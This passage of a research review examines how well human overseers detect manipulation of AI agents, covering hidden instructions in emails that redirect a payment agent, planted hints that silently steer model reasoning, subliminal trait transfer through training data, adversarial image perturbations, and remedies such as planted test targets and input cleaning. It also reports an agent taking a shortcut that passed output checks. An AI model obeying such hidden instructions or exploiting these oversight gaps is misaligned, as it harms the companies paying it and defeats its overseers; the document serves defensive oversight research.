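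These results favor the working-conditions view. In most of the tasks, people could have seen the effect of the manipulation or made it visible with a simple test. Detection changed with interruptions, recent failures and the order of tasks, none of which affects eyesight. The hidden instructions were undetectable, as the perceptual-limit view holds, but this seldom determined whether people noticed the manipulation, because the agent's behavior revealed it. The experiments provide no evidence for the residual-sensitivity view, because none used a forced-choice test or checked whether people who reported nothing had still picked up some sign of the attack.

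### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test how well AI agents carry out ordinary laboratory analyses. The team was better placed to catch errors than any of the participants described above, because its members are experts in the subject, expect errors, and have the job of finding them. They review an agent's output and the record of what it did after it has finished, rather than watching it continuously.

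One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the numbers fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed a check of its output. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps.

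The error was not visible to anyone who looked only at the output, because the numbers were about what a correct analysis would have given. The argument about perceptual limits therefore applies to ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

The lead researcher described a subtler error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. If an agent confuses the two, every label on a recording can shift by one video frame and so mark the wrong moment in the fly's movement. The code runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. On a graph that covers two seconds, a shift of one frame may be too small to see, which would make it the only cue below the perceptual threshold in any of these studies.

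To catch problems early, he looks at a few signals chosen in advance. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their traces on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong before the analysis began. This check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it, and it would not reveal the one-frame shift.

Passi and Singh describe accidental errors and give no detection or false-alarm rates, but their cases show what information overseers need and how much of it there can be. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read that log. If the payment agent produced a tenth as much text for each invoice, reading the logs for one day's 500 payments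 would take about 25 hours.

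## Whether people can find manipulation in an AI's written reasoning

An overseer who reads an agent's written reasoning might learn that the agent noticed a new account number and concluded that the supplier had changed banks. An attacker can also manipulate the agent through this text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that, across 45,000 samples, hints planted in the reasoning of three models reliably changed their answers.

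Every word of an AI's written reasoning is legible, so the text has no perceptual threshold like that of a faint image. The term "threshold" applies only by analogy, because the link between a sentence and what the agent does next is hard to detect.

Researchers can measure how well people find manipulation in written reasoning with the same methods they use for perception. They can show people several sentences, ask which one influenced the outcome, and convert the scores into d′. They can also show people a mix of altered and unaltered reasoning and count hits and false alarms.

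The comparison with perceptual thresholds fails because a sentence has no physical intensity to increase. An experimenter can raise the contrast of a hidden face until everyone sees it, but enlarging the type doesn't make a sentence's influence easier to see. The closest equivalent to signal strength is how much the sentence changes the outcome, and a sentence that changes it a lot can look just like one that doesn't change it at all. Readers may therefore not reach 75% correct at any strength.

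In a side-by-side test, a reader can see which words differ between an agent's original reasoning and an altered copy, but may still not know which is the original.

### Which sentences influence later ones

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences a model relied on. They used 30 pieces of reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote about 15 school arithmetic problems.

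To test whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, Levy and colleagues deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose its most likely next word, so chance could not alter the result. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted one. Another model scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. Scores of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change, and the cases in between were discarded. Levy and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the scoring model every time.

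Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the arithmetic problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four marked sentences, only one of which influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin without that sentence.

Participants chose correctly among four options 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15. An observer with that sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 1.5% of targets. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer did no better. Nobody scored above 48%, but scores varied slightly more than they would from guessing, so a few participants may have had some skill.

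The average combines different results for the two models. Participants were right on 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1 (a d′ of about 0.45) but only 20.9% of those about Qwen3-32B. The second score is below chance, which means that something in the text led readers to the wrong sentences. With so few questions per model, a handful of misleading ones could have caused this.

Even when participants agreed, they were often wrong. On 25 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct for only 40% of those questions. Pooling overseers' judgments would help little here, because the overseers share the same mistaken reading.

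One of the questions suggests a reason for the low scores. A runner does 60-meter sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began to plan its approach instead of writing the target sentence. The earlier sentence that mentions 60 meters is a natural choice, but deleting it made no difference because the model could still read that figure in the problem.

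The test measures what changes the next sentence, and that change may not affect the final answer. Both models solved all 15 problems. An overseer cares more about which sentence changed the payment, and this experiment doesn't show how often she would miss it.

### Which steps change the final answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the link between each step and the final answer. They stopped a model at every step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. A step's importance, or advantage, is the change in that proportion when the step is added:

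advantage = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, without the step)

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, fewer than one step in 50 qualified.

The wording of a reasoning step can reveal little about how much the step affects the final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps asking whether it had made a mistake, one about the problem setup and the other about the coordinates of a point. The step about the setup had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the one about the coordinates raised it from about 52% to 94%.

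The readers in this study were AI models, not people. Without special training, even the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on reasoning that ended in a right answer.

The gap was just as wide for the steps that the trained models were most confident about. When the models flagged the top 0.5% of steps, 55% to 60% of the flags in wrong answers were correct, compared with 8% to 16% in right answers.

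Du and colleagues warn that the difference may be partly spurious, because the important step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to recognize. Whatever the cause, a trained model's difficulty with right answers suggests that the text contains little usable information about which steps matter, which would limit human readers too.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to manipulation, Du and colleagues gave a model 100 accounts of personal conflicts whose authors most online readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then added a hint suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The model's agreement with that view rose from 37% to 95%. The share of its responses with any reasoning step that affected the verdict fell from 58% to 15%, so the hint had usually settled the verdict before the model began writing.

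A hidden instruction in an email could, in the same way, determine where a payment goes without leaving a decisive sentence in the agent's reasoning. For detecting an attack, though, it matters more whether the reasoning contains something that looks wrong. If the agent wrote that the email told it to use a new account, that remark would alert the overseer even if deleting it didn't change the payment.

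### Reasoning that researchers deliberately altered

Two experiments tested whether people notice such signs. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario, and an AI model's moral judgment of the scenario with its reasoning. Some participants saw sound reasoning, while the others saw reasoning in which the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail. The researchers then asked everyone whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

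Participants wrongly reported an error in 15.5% of the sound reasoning. This false-alarm rate, which most of the experiments with working agents lacked, makes it possible to calculate sensitivity (d′). The last column gives estimates of what readers with the same sensitivity would catch if they had to keep false alarms to 1%.

| Alteration | Reported | d′ | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
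| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 6% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 19% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 21% |

Each person judged only one item, so these values describe the group. If participants differed in how readily they reported errors, a typical individual's d′ was somewhat higher.

The missing steps most closely match the behavior of a steered agent, which could follow a hidden instruction without mentioning it. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have mistaken a missing step for ordinary brevity, since people often leave out obvious points.

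Tone also affected how often people reported errors. They did so 50% of the time when the reasoning used words like "perhaps" and 41% when it used words like "definitely". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages appear to include responses to sound reasoning, because they average about 46%, which is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the three altered kinds. Some of the drop may therefore be because people needed more evidence before they reported an error.

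People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors, so an overseer who already thinks a payment looks right may be the least likely to find the flaw in the agent's case for it.

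*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people find errors in arithmetic solutions, where an error is easier to prove. Each of 125 students checked ten solutions, nine with an inserted error and one without. Students who read plain text correctly judged whether a solution had an error 73.5% of the time and found the faulty step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive diagram of the steps, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%.

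A student who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have judged 90% correctly, so the first figure in each pair is a weak measure of sensitivity. Each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment barely measured false alarms. The scores for finding the faulty step are more informative, because solutions had four to seven steps and guessing would have found the right one only 14% to 25% of the time.

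These students did far better than Levy and colleagues' participants, although both studies drew on the same collection of school arithmetic problems. This is probably because the studies asked different questions. A reader can check a calculation against the problem but has no similar way to check a sentence's influence. For the same reason, an overseer should be more likely to catch a false statement about a supplier than a true one that the attacker inserted to sway the agent's decision.

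Neither experiment tested reasoning that someone had altered to steer a model. The researchers inserted mistakes for readers to find, whereas an attacker would choose a change that reads well and still has the intended effect. Readers would therefore probably detect a deliberate attack less often than they detected the contradictions and wrong calculations.

### Reasoning that people find easy to follow

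If readers struggle with a model's reasoning, a company might give them a clearer version. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations of it written afterward, and short, correct derivations generated by an algorithm. They trained four smaller models on each kind and had 100 people, 25 per kind, rate examples on a five-point scale.

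Training on the raw reasoning gave the best results for three of the four models, but people rated that reasoning the hardest to follow. They gave it 3.46 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for the algorithm's derivations, and 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31. A developer who chooses training text only for performance may end up with a model whose reasoning is mentally demanding for its overseers to follow.

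People rated the summaries and explanations highly, including on whether they helped them understand why DeepSeek-R1 had reached its conclusion. But GPT-4o-mini wrote these accounts after DeepSeek-R1 had finished. The ratings measure only how clear an account seems, so they don't show whether it is true or whether readers could find an error in it. The overseer in the accounts department sees only a short summary of the agent's reasoning, which may read smoothly but leave out the one odd remark that would have alerted her.

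Even experienced readers have trouble with long or disorganized reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine people who knew reasoning models well and asked them to find the errors in a sample of reasoning. Four said they had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or returned to correct an earlier step. Others complained of repetition and the lack of a summary. Some participants began with the plan, and others with the key assumptions or results.

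Chen and colleagues then built a tool that diagrams the reasoning and marks suspected errors, and 16 people tried it. One of them traced a wrong answer about baseball to a statistic that the model had first qualified with "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as fact, though the model had found no new evidence for it. Someone who read only those steps would have had no reason to doubt it. The participants rated the tool highly for locating errors (6.25 out of 7), but this rating doesn't measure how many errors they found.

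### Subliminal learning

The hardest case for a reader is text whose meaning has nothing to do with the trait it passes on. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure and repeat it:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
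2. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

A person who read the lists would find only numbers. The trait seems to pass from teacher to student through small differences in the numbers each would have chosen. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work found that the effect disappears if training skips the places where the two models' predictions differ.

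Reading more carefully wouldn't help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the teacher's preference raises the frequency of the digit 7 from 10% to 10.5%. Even a perfect count of the 7s in a list of ten three-digit numbers would give a d′ of only about 0.09, but a count over 10,000 such lists would give a d′ of about 9. A program could detect the difference if it had lists the same teacher produced without the preference, but no one could tell from the extra 7s that the teacher loved cats.

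The reader can see every digit, unlike a sub-threshold change to an image. But pointing to a particular digit would not help her recognize the trait, as it would help her notice an overlooked account number, because the signal exists only as a pattern across many lists. Only a model that trains on those lists responds to it.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none. Before training, it named them in 8.9%.

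Their experiments used small models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose which method its training service uses, so it is less certain that LoRA explains those results.

Subliminal learning also happens during training, so an attacker could not use it to redirect today's payment by putting a list of numbers in an email the agent reads. But someone could plant a preference in the training data before the company installs the agent, and a person who inspected that data would approve it.

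### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Readers in all of these studies had some text to read. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A better summary or diagram can't help an overseer find manipulation in reasoning that an AI never writes down. If an agent paying an invoice chooses the attacker's account number without writing anything about the choice, the overseer can only compare the invoice, the proposed transfer and the company's own records.

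## Ways to improve detection while a person keeps watch

An employer can try to help an overseer catch more manipulations by lowering her criterion for reporting them, raising her sensitivity or reducing her lapses of attention. Most experiments on these remedies come from baggage screening, mammography and laboratory searches for letters.

### What a lower criterion achieves

The simplest remedy is to ask the overseer to report more often. Suppose her sensitivity (d′) to a faint change in an invoice image is 0.5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, her hit rate is Φ(0.5 − 2.33), or about 3%. If her employer accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, her hit rate rises to Φ(0.5 − 1.28), or about 22%.

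She now catches over six times as many manipulations, but she also stops about 50 legitimate payments a day instead of five. The next table shows the effect of the same change on three kinds of manipulation, assuming that 100 of 100,000 payments are manipulated.

| Manipulation | d′ | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 10% false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
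| Undisplayed, with no visible effect | 0 | 1 | 10 | 999 |
| Faint change to the image | 0.5 | 3 | 22 | About 490 |
| Readable but only mildly suspicious detail | 2 | 37 | 76 | About 230 |

In the first row, she does no better than someone who stops payments at random. For the faint change, her extra reports are only about twice as good as random ones. A lower criterion helps most with the readable detail, if she reads it. If she approves the payment without reading the account number, lowering her criterion makes no difference.

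### Feedback, motivation and reward

Kunar and colleagues tested whether criticism makes people report more. Untrained volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. After each block of images, one group read made-up feedback that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than volunteers who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their criterion fell, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Telling another group that they were doing better than average did not affect their errors.

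In a second experiment, the researchers also told volunteers that they were raising too many false alarms. These volunteers still raised more false alarms than those who got no feedback, and the difference in missed cancers between the two groups was no longer reliable.

An employer could not keep inventing error rates indefinitely, and an overseer who found out might stop believing the real ones. Honest appeals had mixed results. Volunteers who read a passage about how mammogram research may help save lives missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one. Their false alarms did not reliably increase, though with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small rise. Their criterion fell, meaning they needed less evidence to report a cancer, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell cancers from normal images, did not reliably change.

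Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses and raised sensitivity when people looked for a letter T among Ls, but not when they searched mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the medical images may already have motivated everyone. A pledge might likewise add little for an overseer who knows she is protecting her company's money.

Larger rewards for rare targets can also help, as in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, where participants earned points toward a £25 lottery. But earlier studies of such rewards had mixed results.

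According to the formula for the best criterion, a larger reward for hits should make people report more readily, which also means more false alarms. Another problem is that a company can pay a bonus only for attacks it knows about. With one real attack a year, an overseer would almost never have a chance to earn one.

### Planted targets

A company can give an overseer more chances to catch manipulated payments by planting some among the real ones and telling her afterward whether she caught them. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which predates airport screening, to a suggestion about radar monitoring and industrial inspection that Broadbent discussed in 1964.

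In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that pairing searchers, forcing people to answer more slowly and adding more common targets were among the remedies that failed. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets.

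*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, with a target in 2% of them. Wolfe and colleagues inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a target, and gave feedback only during those bursts. Volunteers then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. But they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same.

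Later studies of cytologists and airport screeners found that bursts lowered the criterion and also raised sensitivity. The benefit seems to wear off within a few dozen images, so an overseer who handles one payment a minute might need another burst within the hour.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a target, and the students received no feedback on them. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 250 real displays increased hits on the real targets about as much as a single burst did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

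In a later experiment, 32 people looked for either a T or an O while the researchers tracked their eyes. With planted targets, the hit rate on real ones rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Becker and colleagues attribute such gains to better sensitivity, since false alarms did not reliably change. But false alarms were so rare that this is weak evidence of better sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate began at 1%, a lower criterion alone could produce the extra hits while raising that rate to only about 1.8%, which is one more false alarm per person in the 120 real displays without a target.

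The eye movements are more persuasive because they show that planted targets changed where people looked. People never looked at the target in 12.5% of displays that had one, down from 17.8%. They did not inspect more items in displays without a target, but they looked first at items resembling the kind of target that the researchers planted most often.

This also limits how much planted targets can help. In another experiment, people who were given planted targets of only one kind became no better at finding the other kind. Planting swapped account numbers might teach an overseer to read the account number first, but it wouldn't necessarily help her notice an inflated amount. An attacker who learned what the company plants could use a different kind of manipulation.

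Even without feedback on the planted targets, people found more of the kind that appeared most often, which suggests that they improved mainly because they came to think it was more common. But feedback seemed to help with the kind planted less often, perhaps because people who miss a planted target learn nothing from it unless someone points it out.

Planting at this rate would be expensive for a company. The experiments with two kinds of target used one planted display for every three real ones, which would add about 167 payments to the 500 the overseer checks each day. Targets appeared in 20% of the real displays in those experiments, so Becker and colleagues did not test targets as rare as attacks on a payment system.

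### Threat image projection at airports

Airports routinely plant targets using threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a banned item presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the bag's image again without the added item. If it didn't, staff examine the bag further.

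The most extensive evidence is on how well the system works as a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real banned items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, roughly the difference between finding 79% and 85% of items.

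About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliable first indication of performance, as long as the images were hard enough. Deciding whether someone should be retrained required more images. At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, the overseer in the accounts department would see about 15 planted payments a day, so her employer could first estimate her hit rate within seven working days.

The airport data could not show whether screeners also raised more false alarms, because the system counted every rejected bag, including those with oversized bottles of liquid. An accounts department could measure false alarms better by recording the outcome of each report that someone checked.

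There is less evidence that the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted it detected more threats than airports that did not. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, and performance data are often classified. In the four-year study, scores on planted images rose over time, but screeners may have become better at finding threats or just more familiar with the stored images.

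Planted images can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to recognize the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

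Planted payments could have a similar flaw. If the company typed a new account number into a proposed transfer, the agent's log would not show the agent reading that number anywhere. A more realistic test would run the agent on a manipulated email in an isolated copy of the payment system, then show the overseer whatever the agent did.

Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who reports a bag and learns that the software added nothing may assume the bag is safe. An overseer who sees the message "this was not a test" might likewise assume a suspicious payment is safe, although the message means that the payment is real.

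### A second reader

Many breast-screening programs have two people read each mammogram. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether replacing the second reading with a search of images containing planted targets would work better. Under double reading, two volunteers searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one volunteer searched each image, and volunteers used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the volunteers' answers.

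When volunteers searched for letters, planted targets made them more willing to report a target, but the evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) was weak. In searches for simulated tumors, planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. The researchers advised against a clinical trial.

The comparison may even have favored the planted targets, because that system took more time for the same number of images per person. In the letter experiment, volunteers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target under the planted-target system, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Each experiment also had only seven pairs of volunteers, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

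Studies disagree about how much double reading helps. Wolfe and colleagues found that if one searcher missed a target, the other usually did too, but Kunar and colleagues found in 2021 that a second reader reduced misses.

The target's visibility may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Errors in visual search*, misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random, whereas people are more likely to miss the same faint target each time they see it. If two overseers each miss 10% of swapped account numbers because their attention lapses at unrelated moments, only 1% of the swaps will get past both.

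A second overseer adds much less when manipulations are faint, and nothing when they aren't displayed. One overseer catches 8.5% of manipulations at her perceptual threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If either of two overseers can stop a payment and their combined false-alarm rate must stay at 1%, each must keep her own rate to about 0.5%, at which she catches about 5% of manipulations. Together they catch about 10% if their errors are independent. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same changes, as with the pooled judgments of altered photographs.

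### Breaks, rotation and correcting mistakes

European rules require airport screeners to stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes and take a break or change tasks. This schedule resembles Mackworth's half-hour turns, which kept detection steady. But Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline in performance over an hour of simulated screening, whether or not screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, though those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

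*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a four-month trial at an airport, in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The hit rate on planted images stayed stable over longer sessions when workload was low or average, but fell when workload was high. The researchers suggest that airports consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

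Screeners in the trial could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. The data from late in the hour therefore came mainly from people who felt able to continue, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if everyone had to work the full hour.

An earlier airport study also found that workload mattered. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so misses more than doubled. This suggests that an overseer who checks one payment a minute needs breaks less urgently than one who follows a fast stream of log entries.

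Planted targets could help an employer decide when to offer a break. *Error-prone states in visual search*, a reanalysis of several search experiments, found that errors often came soon after other errors, especially when people received no feedback. Missing a planted payment could therefore signal an error-prone spell. But with 15 planted payments a day, one appears about every half hour, so a ten-minute spell would usually fall between two of them and go unnoticed.

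Another remedy for lapses is to let people take back an answer. This helped Fleck and Mitroff's participants, but Peltier and Becker report that other researchers could not replicate the benefit. In the breast-screening comparison, volunteers could also change their answers but did so on only 2.8% of images. Still, holding each approved transfer for a few minutes would have little downside and would let an overseer correct a mistake she noticed just after clicking.

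### Training and selection

Training is one of the few remedies aimed directly at sensitivity. Teaching an overseer what attacks look like has the same weakness as planting them, since the next attack may look different. Training can instead teach her what ordinary items look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, researchers taught novices to recognize 14 categories of harmless items and tested them on simulated baggage. Across four experiments, the novices could search effectively by recognizing what was safe.

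An overseer could similarly learn each supplier's usual bank, amounts and billing dates. She might then notice that an account number is new, even if she doesn't know how an attacker changed it. This would help her catch visible changes she would otherwise overlook and the visible effects of hidden text, but not a pixel change she cannot see.

*Errors in visual search* also found that a simple way of drawing attention to faint targets somewhat reduced consistent misses. People probably have to know where to look to benefit, as many of the phone users had to before they could see the faint text.

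An employer could also choose people who search well. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on visual memory, sustained attention, personality and other traits. Together, five measures accounted for over half of the variation in how well students found targets that appeared in 10% of displays. A short search test in which half the displays had a target accounted for about 45% of the variation by itself (r = 0.67).

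The students who did better on rare targets also took longer to decide that a display contained no target (correlation of 0.79). Yet forcing people to wait before answering has not reliably helped. People made to wait may not use the extra time to search, as careful searchers presumably do.

### Asking for a rating or ranking

An overseer who answers yes or no for each payment sets the criterion herself. If she instead rates each payment from 1 ("certainly fine") to 5 ("certainly manipulated"), her employer can choose which ratings lead to a check. The employer might normally check only the 4s and 5s, then add the 3s after a bank warns of a new fraud. Ratings don't change her sensitivity, and she may still give high ratings less often after months without an attack.

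Having the overseer rank payments by suspicion prevents that drift. If she must name the ten most suspicious of the day's 500 payments, however ordinary they all seem, her false-alarm rate is fixed at about 2%. She would include a manipulated payment among the ten about 48% of the time with a d′ of 2, but only 6% of the time with a d′ of 0.5.

In one experiment described by Becker and colleagues, researchers asked people to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But with this method people choose an item in every display, even when there is no target. In a second experiment, other researchers therefore also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, and the effect returned.

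The company should not let the overseer herself dismiss the ten invoices she flagged. Someone could instead call each supplier on a known telephone number, which would settle whether the invoice is genuine without relying on anyone's impression of it.

### Applying these remedies to AI agents

Researchers have tried a few remedies on people working with AI, such as HAT-Lab's warnings and the interactive diagrams of a model's arithmetic. The results on planted targets, false feedback, rewards, double reading and breaks come from other kinds of search tasks.

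These results probably carry over best to visible details in a fixed place, such as an account number on an invoice. A screener looking for a gun and an overseer looking for a changed number both have to keep checking items that are nearly always harmless. The results carry over less well to an agent's reasoning, where a misleading sentence need not resemble any earlier one and its influence may not be visible in the text.

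Attackers can adapt, so the company would have to keep changing the test manipulations it plants. Its measured hit rate would apply only to the kinds of attack it had thought of.

Planted attacks could still help an overseer guard against instructions hidden in an email's code, even though she cannot see them. If a hidden instruction makes the agent propose a payment to a new account, practice with such cases could teach her to check the account number against the company's records before approving the transfer.

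## Ways to shift detection from people to machines

A company can use software to make manipulations visible to an overseer, remove them before the agent reads them, or detect them. Practice, rest and feedback do not help an overseer see an instruction that never reaches her screen, and even with them she will miss most faint changes.

### Making a manipulation visible

If the company has a clean copy of an image, software can exaggerate every difference from it. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) did this to help people judge computer-generated video frames whose flaws were too faint to compare reliably. For each color value, the software calculates

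new value = original + α × (altered − original)

where α is the amplification factor. The researchers used an α of 2, which turns a change of eight steps into one of 16. If an overseer's sensitivity (d′) rises in proportion to the size of the change, an α of 4 would raise it from 0.5 to 2. Her hit rate at 1% false alarms would then go from about 3% to 37%.

Amplification can also erase differences between manipulations, because no pixel value can exceed 255. Suppose the original value is 240, and two manipulations raise it by four and eight steps. Amplifying these changes eightfold should give 272 and 304, but both values become 255 and look the same.

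Software with a clean copy can find the change by itself, so amplification is mainly useful for showing the overseer where the change is. She can then judge whether it affects the account number.

Some tools can look for signs of manipulation without the original image. *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) tested a program that enhances irregularities in an image, such as traces of compression and uneven noise. The program improved or preserved the performance of most forgery detectors tested. But in one failure, it left a pasted object intact and distorted the genuine area around it, so an overseer might suspect the wrong part of the picture.

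Magnifying an image helps when a screen has shrunk it or the text is tiny. It helped some of the phone users make out faint text.

To catch an instruction hidden in an email's code, the overseer needs to see the text that the agent received. That code can run to several pages, so the software should highlight only the words that the agent received but the mail program did not show. Legitimate emails also contain such words, including preview lines and descriptions of pictures, and an overseer who sees harmless highlights every day may stop reading them.

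### Removing a manipulation before the agent reads it

Software can delete comments and invisible text from an email before it reaches the agent. It can also take a screenshot of the email and have the agent read that instead. The agent and the overseer then work from the same material, so an instruction has to be on the screen to reach the agent. Faint text and altered pixels would still get through, and the agent would lose some useful information, such as the true destination of a link.

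The usual ways to clean an image are to compress it, shrink it or round its pixel values. Rounding is less effective than it seems. If the software rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 32, a change of eight disappears about three times in four and otherwise becomes a change of 32. The average change is still eight, so the combined effect on a simple linear model is the same on average. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can increase the effect by choosing pixels with values close to a rounding boundary.

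Veerabadran and colleagues designed their perturbations to survive shrinking, rotation and shifting, which shows that attackers can anticipate a cleaning step. Redgrave and Czajka note that many promising defenses later failed against more determined or more intelligent attackers. A company should therefore test a cleaning step against attacks designed to get past it.

### Training models to resist small changes

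Adversarial training tries to make the agent's vision model insensitive to changes that people can't see. For each training image, the software searches for the perturbation within a limit ε that increases the model's error the most. It then adjusts the model to reduce that worst-case error. With J again standing for the error, θ for the model's parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label, the aim is to find

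the θ that minimizes the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where no value in δ exceeds ε

If ε could be set at the edge of what people notice, only visible changes would fool the model.

Redgrave and Czajka, whose survey tested whether people notice such changes, also measured how well this training works. They trained models to recognize 200 bird species, then attacked the models with a standard set of four methods. The last row shows their own version of the training, which leaves the bird itself unaltered.

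| Training | Clean images | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial, sparing the bird | 52.3% | 42.7% | 33.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |

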